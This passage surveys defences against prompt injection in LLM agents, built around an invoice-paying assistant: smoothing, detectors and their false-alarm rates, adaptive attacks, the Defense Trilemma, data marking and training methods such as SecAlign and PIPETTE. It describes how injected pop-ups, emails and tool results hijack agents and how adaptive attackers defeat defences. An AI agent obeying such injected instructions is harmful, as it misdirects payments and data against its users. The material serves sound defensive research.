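Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields can still carry an attack, such as an instruction in a field meant for a person's name. The main agent also has to know in advance which fields it needs, which is difficult in open-ended research. Their check is looser than the one in the invoice example, because the main agent accepts any answer in valid JSON, a common format for structured data, and the declared types only guide the worker. Ordinary software could enforce each type and range with almost no overhead, which would help with numbers and dates but not with names.

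### Randomised smoothing

Unlike the methods described so far, randomised smoothing comes with a guarantee, though only for small numerical changes, such as slightly altered pixel values. The software adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, has a classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that nobody can change the answer by altering the picture by less than

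R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

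The proof relies on two similar pictures producing largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, which limits how much the share of copies with each label can differ between them. In this example, at least 74% of the copies still get the original label after an alteration of size 0.32. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, an alteration of 0.64 could change one pixel value by 163, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. Spread over every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would change each one by less than half a step.

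The noise also hides detail, so the classifier makes more mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Noise (σ) | Correct without an attack | Guaranteed radius | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

Later systems improved on these guarantees by using another model to remove the noise before classifying each copy. They still have to run the classifier many times, because they can only estimate pA from a sample. If 100 copies all receive the same label, the designer can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.75, compared with 1.6 if 10,000 copies all receive the same label.

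The guarantee offers little protection against changes in meaning. A forger might change "38" to "40" on a photographed delivery note by altering 100 pixel values by 200 steps each. This alteration would have a size of about 7.8, far outside the guaranteed radius, although a person would see only a small edit. The measure suits text even less, because changing one word to another can't be done in tiny steps.

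*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts changed words instead. In its opening example, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline reverses a model's judgement of whether the sentence is favourable. To prevent this, the software first shortens the text to its most informative words. It then makes many copies, replacing a random selection of the words in each with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning has drifted and uses the label the model gives most often to the rest.

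Suppose someone changes d of the n words, and each copy keeps s words. The probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. In the basic version with two possible labels, the answer cannot change if the winning label's share is greater than 0.5 + Δ. If each copy keeps 6 of 20 words, one changed word gives a Δ of 0.30, so the winning label needs more than 80% of the copies. Two changed words would require 102%, which is impossible. If each copy keeps only 2 of the 20 words, a share of 90% is enough to cover four changed words, but each copy then contains very little of the original text.

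*CluCERT* gets larger guarantees by multiplying Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how well the replacements preserve meaning. The argument is clearer for earlier methods that blanked words, because a synonym still depends on the word it replaces. The guarantee also applies to the shortened text, although changing a word in the original could change which words the software keeps.

An injected 15-word sentence would be far outside any of these guarantees. Changing only a few words can also reverse a sentence's meaning. "Pay the new account, not the old one" and "Pay the old account, not the new one" differ in only two words, so a guarantee covering two changed words would require the system to give both sentences the same answer.

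## Detecting manipulated inputs

A company can also leave an invoice unchanged and run a detector that flags inputs whose scores pass a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless invoices, so a useful test reports both the detection rate (the share of manipulated inputs flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged).

### How detectors produce a score

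Each kind of detector looks for a different sign of manipulation and misses attacks that lack it.

| Detector | Source of the score | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A match with a listed phrase | The attacker uses a known wording |
| Improbable-text measure | The probability of the text under a language model | The attack looks unlike normal writing |
| Trained classifier | A small model trained on labelled examples | The attack resembles those in the training data |
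| Known-answer test | Whether a model still carries out a simple test instruction | The injected text pulls a model away from other instructions |
| Model as judge | A model's answer to a question about the input | The question covers the attacker's goal |
| Activation probe | A model's internal activations as it reads the input | Different attacks leave a similar trace |

Like the command filters discussed earlier, all of these detectors may miss false data, such as a fraudster's account number.

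Pattern rules are the simplest detectors. The rule-based detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) flags a text if any pattern matches. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested 75 handwritten patterns covering ten categories of attack. Of the texts they flagged, 99.2% were attacks, but they found only 14.1% of all the attacks. Such rules make a good first filter because they take little compute and their flags are seldom wrong, but they need other detectors after them to catch the attacks they miss.

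Improbable-text measures use perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the tokens of a text low probabilities:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The perplexity of a text is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose an email of 500 tokens contains ten tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the rest each have a probability of 1 in 20. The perplexity of the whole email is about 23, which is too small a rise to stand out. Windowed perplexity applies the same calculation to short stretches of the text, and a window that covers only the gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000.

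In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the ordinary and windowed perplexity filters both caught every attack string that an optimisation program had produced. When the program also aimed for low perplexity, its strings almost always passed the ordinary filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics. On invoices, a filter could likewise flag legitimate product codes and account numbers because they are improbable text, yet miss a fraudulent sentence such as "We have changed banks".

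A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from thousands of labelled examples. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and software typically flags anything above 0.5.

A known-answer test gives a separate model a trivial task along with the suspect text. *DataSentinel* (2025) generates a random key, for example of seven characters, and instructs the model to repeat it once while ignoring the text that follows. The rule is

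flag x if k does not appear in g(s, x)

where x is the suspect text, s the test instruction, k the key and g the model's answer. If the text contains an instruction that the model obeys instead, the key goes missing. The attacker can't simply supply the key, because it is secret. But the test measures only whether the text distracts the model, so a false invoice total passes, and so does an instruction that leaves the model free to repeat the key.

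With a model as judge, the score can come from the probabilities of its first word. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, showed two open models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1%, the judges detected between 54% and 78% of the injections in agents' tool results.

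The wording of a judge's prompt can greatly change both its detection rate and its false positive rate. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a judge with four differently worded prompts. With one, the judge detected 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives. With another, which told the model to act as a security analyst, it detected 93% with 18.9% false positives, and it flagged 91% of the harmless emails from one benchmark. A company that changes even a few words in its judge's prompt should therefore measure the detection and false positive rates again.

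Fomin's activation probes take the list of numbers h that the model has computed by the last token of the user's message, multiply each number by a learned weight and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. Fomin trained these probes on labelled attacks, unlike the probe described earlier that learned only from ordinary mistakes. At a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 53% of indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, caught 37% but flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts. Fomin reports that the probe keeps its lead when the two false positive rates are equal. A company that rents a commercial model can't see its activations, but it could run a smaller open model alongside and probe that one.

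### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious documents with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million documents, the detector would flag about 95 malicious documents and about 10,000 benign ones.

| Documents | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are right, or 0.94%. In general, if m is the share of documents that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

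(m × d) / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

Raising the detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 100 malicious documents, only 0.99% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about half. On the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about one page in 124,000, about one in 1,300 of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

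If the company blocked every flagged document automatically, it would stop about 105 harmless ones for each attack. That may be acceptable for an agent that reads web pages and can easily use another page, but much less so for supplier invoices. Having a clerk check every alarm instead would take about 500 hours at three minutes each. By the rule given earlier for queries, if 0.94% of alarms are correct, a five-euro check is still worthwhile when it could prevent a loss of more than about 530 euros.

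The company can raise the share of alarms that are correct by running the detector where attacks are more common. If one in 50 emails announcing new bank details is fraudulent, and the two rates stay the same, 66% of the alarms on those emails are correct. The rates may well be worse there, since honest and fraudulent announcements look alike, but the gain is large enough that some of it would remain even if the rates were somewhat worse.

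False alarms do more harm in agents because one task can involve many tool results, and a single alarm may stop the task. Liu measured this by running the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without an attack. The classifier PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these harmless results, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated.

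A stricter threshold reduces false positives but can also make a detector miss most attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections but wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless results in the same test set. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 2.1% of the injections.

### Why a high test score can mislead

A detector can score well because the test resembles its training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested one classifier in two ways. Accuracy was 100% on a random tenth of the data, but fell to 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types left out of training. In the random test, 70% of the examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example, so the classifier had largely seen them before.

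Fomin found the same problem across 17 collections of prompts. In an ordinary test, where training and test examples came from the same collections, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and trained the probe on the other 16, the overall AUROC was 0.912. For three other models, AUROC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points. Detection rates also varied widely. On one collection of tool attacks, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none.

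Part of the explanation may be that many collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by identifying its source, without detecting an attack. Fomin showed that a simple classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that looked like such shortcuts hardly changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

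Liu tested fifteen published classifiers on three benchmarks. BIPIA inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, supply tool results like those an agent reads. The table shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that false alarms would stop at the default threshold, and the detection rate on each benchmark at a 1% false positive rate.

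| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which is almost useless on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu placed in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not, although the 55.8% figure is based on only nine attacks. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help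 when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on injections in documents and tool results, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training sources.

False positive rates carried over better. Detectors that often raised false alarms on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, though their behaviour on ordinary prose predicted little. A company can measure false alarms on its own past tool results without needing any attacks. The formatting of tool results also affects the false positive rate. Removing the field labels from AgentDojo results cut PIGuard's default false positive rate from 20% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection, though at a 1% false positive rate it still caught only 3% of attacks.

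Liu's detection rates are somewhat generous because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure the result. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses separate texts for the two steps, which is closer to a company's situation. Liu also fixed all the attacks in advance.

### When the attacker responds to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which are revised to get past a particular defence, defeated twelve published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

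Two benchmarks from November 2026 compare fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse websites for a user. Each page had a pop-up with a routine notice, such as an expired session, but its button led to a harmful download or a page the attacker controlled. The destination did not appear on screen. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

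The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes into 180 pages for each of two types of agent. Computer-use agents receive only screenshots, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both types ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could test up to ten versions of each page. The researchers then ran the selected version three more times.

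| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard (checks the screenshot) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (adds examples of caution to the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B (trained detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
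| Embedding-I (image classifier) | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |

Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both types of agent. This average is a poor guide to the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Embedding-I flagged none of those pages, so evasion can't explain why attacks against it later succeeded several points more often. The attacker had found pages that fooled the agent more reliably. SnapGuard's results are much stronger evidence that adaptation helps the attacker, because it stopped most of the fixed attacks but let about four in five through once the attacker adapted.

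SnapGuard's early success was partly luck. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders around the browser-use pages pushed most of them below its threshold. Several defences in the study also cut the success of an older set of pop-ups to almost zero, but those pop-ups stated their harmful aim openly. A developer who tested only on those pop-ups would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

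To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran each defence 60 times per agent on clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner. The detectors raised none. DeAction, which judges actions, raised an alarm in 43 of the 60 browser-use runs and 5 of the 60 computer-use runs. Zero alarms in 60 runs does not establish that a detector's false positive rate is near zero, since a detector with a true rate of almost 5% would produce that result about one time in 20.

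The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It then stopped every fixed attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The agents in this benchmark all ran on fairly small models, and a stronger model might ignore more of the pop-ups without any defence.

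*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defence against users who try to get harmful content from a model. The defence marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. After the model answers, the same model rereads the answer without the conversation, and software replaces it with a refusal if the model judges it harmful. In the fixed test, each of 300 harmful requests was sent once, in its standard wording. In the adaptive test, another model had up to ten attempts at each request.

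| Model and defence | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, marking as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
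| Llama 3.1 8B, marking as data | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Llama, the fixed test shows no advantage for the safety reminder over marking the message as data. Against repeated attempts, however, marking is about twice as easy to defeat as the reminder. The reminder also makes the model refuse more safe requests, so the better choice depends on how much harm an unnecessary refusal does. These safe requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

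Most of the adaptive attacker's advantage came from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 requests to the layered Qwen system, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. Making refusals less informative would therefore help little, but limiting attempts might help a lot.

The check on the answer also worked as a detector. On Qwen in the fixed test, 18.3% of attacks would have succeeded without it and 9.7% succeeded with it, so it caught about 47% of the harmful answers that reached it. On Llama it caught about a third. It caused only 16 of the 49 refusals of safe requests on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Checking the answer seems to be a better trade-off than adding another instruction to the prompt. In this form, though, it would not protect the invoice assistant, because a payment to the wrong account contains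 nothing that looks harmful.

An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier. A company that turns on its other safeguards only when a detector flags an input takes the same risk, because those safeguards stay off for any attack the detector misses.

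### Harm that no single input reveals

Suppose a supplier's contact emails a company with a new telephone number, and a clerk updates the record. Two weeks later, another email gives a new bank account and invites the company to call and confirm. If a fraudster sent both emails, the confirmation call goes to the fraudster. A detector that scores one email at a time is unlikely to flag either, because each is routine on its own.

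Scoring combinations of inputs quickly becomes impractical. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 5,000 false alarms. A more practical approach is to judge each consequential action just before the assistant takes it, in light of everything that led up to it.

Yan, Li and colleagues tested this approach in *Trust No Tool* (May 2026). Their benchmark has 1,970 episodes in which an agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call, which the defence must accept or reject. A malicious tool behaves plausibly during the trials and does harm only if the final call combines particular settings, for example an export with cross-checking switched off. Each malicious episode has a harmless counterpart with the same task and nearly the same wording.

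| Defence | Malicious calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| Unnamed model as judge | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Word-count classifier, structured record | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |

Yan and colleagues' method, VISTA-Guard, first turns the trials into a short structured record of details such as the number of warnings and identifier changes. A trained model then scores the final call together with that record. To find out which evidence mattered, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the final call, the trials, or both. With only the final call, it rejected 89% of harmless calls. With only the trials, it rejected 41% of harmless calls and accepted 13% of malicious ones. With both, it rejected 19% of harmless calls and accepted 5% of malicious ones.

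That comparison is the best evidence for judging the action together with its history, because the model is the same throughout. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is less fair, since VISTA-Guard trained on this benchmark and GPT-5.4 did not. A simple classifier that received the same structured record also did fairly well. The evidence was sometimes visible, as in an example from the study where two of the three trials produced warnings about mismatched checksums, and a good detector only had to remember them. A tool that gave no warnings would be harder to catch.

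On 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar tools, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones. That many false rejections would make it impractical for blocking calls automatically, but a company might still use it to decide which large payments need a second approval.

### What the Defense Trilemma rules out

Since detectors and sanitisers keep failing against determined attackers, it is natural to ask whether a perfect one is possible. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, an April paper, proved that one class of defences can never be perfect, and checked the proof by computer. The theorem concerns a wrapper, a function D that rewrites each input before the model reads it. A function f gives each input a harm score, and an input is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. No wrapper can have all three of these properties:

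- **Continuity:** similar inputs receive similar rewrites.
- **Preservation:** safe inputs pass through unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten input is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

The theorem also assumes that the harm score changes continuously, that both safe and unsafe inputs exist, and that the space of inputs is connected, meaning it doesn't fall into separate pieces. The space must also be Hausdorff, meaning any two different inputs have non-overlapping neighbourhoods.

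For a proof, suppose inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, the harm score of each is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because it is continuous, it must then leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 has a score equal to the threshold, so it isn't safe, and the wrapper is incomplete.

This first result guarantees only one failure, exactly at the threshold. If the model's behaviour there is a polite refusal, the failure does no harm. Bhatt and colleagues go further by limiting how fast the two functions can change. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance and D by at most K, and z is the input stuck at the threshold, then

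f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L × K × distance(x, z)

Inputs close to z therefore stay close to the threshold after rewriting. If harm also rises steeply enough near z compared with how much the wrapper can reduce it, a whole region of inputs stays unsafe. The researchers tested this result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a wrapper they designed to meet the conditions. The theorem predicted that three groups of prompts would remain unsafe, and all three did. This outcome is consistent with the theorem but is little evidence of how large the region would be for a real product.

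The theorem doesn't apply to most practical defences. Bhatt and colleagues exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, block-lists, classifiers that reject inputs, output checks, combinations of defences, adaptive thresholds and human review. A detector that blocks an invoice falls outside the theorem because changing one character can flip its verdict, so it isn't continuous, and because it rejects some inputs instead of rewriting them. The poor results of detectors in adaptive tests are therefore evidence about the detectors tested, and the theorem doesn't show that better ones are impossible.

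Continuity is an awkward assumption for text, which consists of separate characters, but Bhatt and colleagues also proved a version for finite sets of inputs that doesn't need it. If a wrapper leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must turn at least two different inputs into the same output. This is compatible with good sanitisation, which should turn an invoice with a hidden instruction into the same invoice without it. But nobody can then tell from the cleaned copy that someone tried to attack the company, so the company should keep the original and run its detector on that.

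## Keeping untrusted text from acting as an instruction

A cleaned invoice may still contain an instruction that both the sanitiser and the detector missed. Developers have two ways to try to stop such an instruction from having any effect. They can train the model to rank its sources, so that it obeys the company and the user but treats an invoice or email only as information. Or they can use ordinary software outside the model to decide which actions to allow, whatever the model has read.

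### Marking the data

The simplest way to rank sources is to mark the untrusted text and instruct the model not to obey anything in the marked text. This method, often called spotlighting, needs no training. Software can put delimiters around the email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole text. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

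*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and averaged the results of five fixed attacks. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used AgentDojo, and the table gives its figures for the strongest of seven attacks.

| Measure | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, He and colleagues | 33.3% | 29.1% | 17.1% |
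| Attack success, Ying and colleagues | 45.1% | 0.3% | 17.6% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, He and colleagues | 61.9% | 57.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, Ying and colleagues | 85.0% | 62.5% | 90.0% |

Spotlighting barely helped in one test and almost eliminated the attack in the other. He and colleagues used delimiters, which an attacker can imitate, and these only reduced the success rate of an attack that copies the formatting of a conversation from 46.2% to 45.7%. A different form of marking or a different model could explain the better result in the other test, where the agent also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. Sandwiching had a less dramatic effect on attacks but barely reduced ordinary task completion in either test.

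### Training the model to rank its sources

Structured queries, introduced in StruQ, make it harder to forge the markers that separate the request from the data. The software reserves certain markers for this purpose and deletes them from incoming text. The developer then trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct response is the one it would have given without that instruction. The name recalls the parameterised queries used to prevent SQL injection, but the model still reads the request and the data through one channel. It has only learned to separate them, so it may fail to do so.

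SecAlign adds preference training, in which each example has a good and a bad response to the same input. In the invoice task, the good response pays the supplier and the bad one forwards the customer list because the email asked for it. Let g be the change in the logarithm of the good response's probability since training began, and b the same for the bad response. Leaving out a scaling constant, training reduces

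loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(g − b)))

At the start, g and b are both 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good response and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22. Unlike training on good responses alone, this method directly makes the hijacked response less likely.

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI trains into its models, extends the ranking to every source. System instructions come first, then the user's, then any in tool results and documents. Training includes conflicting instructions, where the model should follow the higher source, and compatible ones, where it can follow both. The company's rule on second approvals therefore outranks both the employee who types "just get this paid today" and the stranger who sends an email. The OpenAI experiments described earlier suggest that more time to reason can help a model apply such a ranking.

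Determined attackers have beaten most of these methods. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) collect the figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. In another study, even non-adaptive attacks succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, which was trained to follow the instruction hierarchy.

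### Results in developers' system cards

Commercial models have improved since then. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest (best) score yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card, an adaptive attack on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario.

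If the 0.41% is a rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. The true share would be lower if some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, as seemed true of earlier Claude models. A company needs to know that share because even one wrong payment may cause serious harm.

The setting also makes a large difference, as Opus 4.6's contrasting results in coding and in graphical interfaces showed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar contrast in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. Failure rates were low when the attack arrived directly in the chat and higher when it came through tools and external content, which is how most attacks reach the invoice assistant.

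Nobody can rank the two companies' models from these figures, because the attacks and settings differ. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.2, unlike Anthropic's, did not separate its injection results by type of agent. The results also go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since come out, and rates can change a lot between versions, as the fivefold drop from Opus 4.8 to its successor shows.

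### When more training attacks give less protection

Developers often collect training examples with an automated attacker, a model rewarded whenever its injection works. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that a more successful attacker often doesn't produce better training data.

They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained agents on each collection, either to imitate good responses or through reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested each agent on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. The table includes PIPETTE, the researchers' own attacker, and gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

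| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

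PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer, but in three of four comparisons, agents trained on PISmith's attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on RL-Hammer's. This doesn't mean that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training.

The evidence for this is thin. With 40 tasks, each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. The fourth is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and chance alone would produce a gap like that between one time in 20 and one time in 10. The rates are also higher than a company should generally expect. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

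The proposed explanation is more convincing than the comparison. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by rewording that trick. RL-Hammer adds a reward for variety, but the attacker earned it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick but few others.

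PIPETTE therefore rewards new tricks. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, and software condenses the descriptions into a list of basic techniques. A new injection then earns a bonus of

success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0, and E is the share of the injection that known techniques already explain. A successful injection that is 90% familiar earns 0.1, and one that is 20% familiar earns 0.8. PIPETTE produced the largest collection and also the most robust agents, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The collections differed in other ways too, which means variety may not account for the whole improvement.

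Training can also make an agent complete fewer ordinary tasks. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama 3.1 8B's completion rate from 40% to 15%, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer openings. The full PIPETTE method avoids this drop in completed tasks by teaching the agent to make two checks as it reasons. The agent looks for instructions in the latest tool result, then checks whether each planned action serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before it.

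He and colleagues then let attackers revise each injection up to about 250 times. One method searched a tree of rewrites and dropped the weak branches. The other generated new injections from the best earlier ones.

| Model | Training against injections | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
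| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

SecOPD trains a model to respond to material containing an injection as a teacher would respond to the same material without it. The untrained Llama probably looks safer than the larger models partly because it is bad at tasks in general, including the attacker's. The instruction hierarchy alone did little to protect gpt-oss-20b from a persistent attacker. PIPETTE did far better, but the attack models had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might do more damage. Even a 5% chance of a hijacked payment is too high for a company that pays thousands of invoices.

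### CaMeL and the invoice

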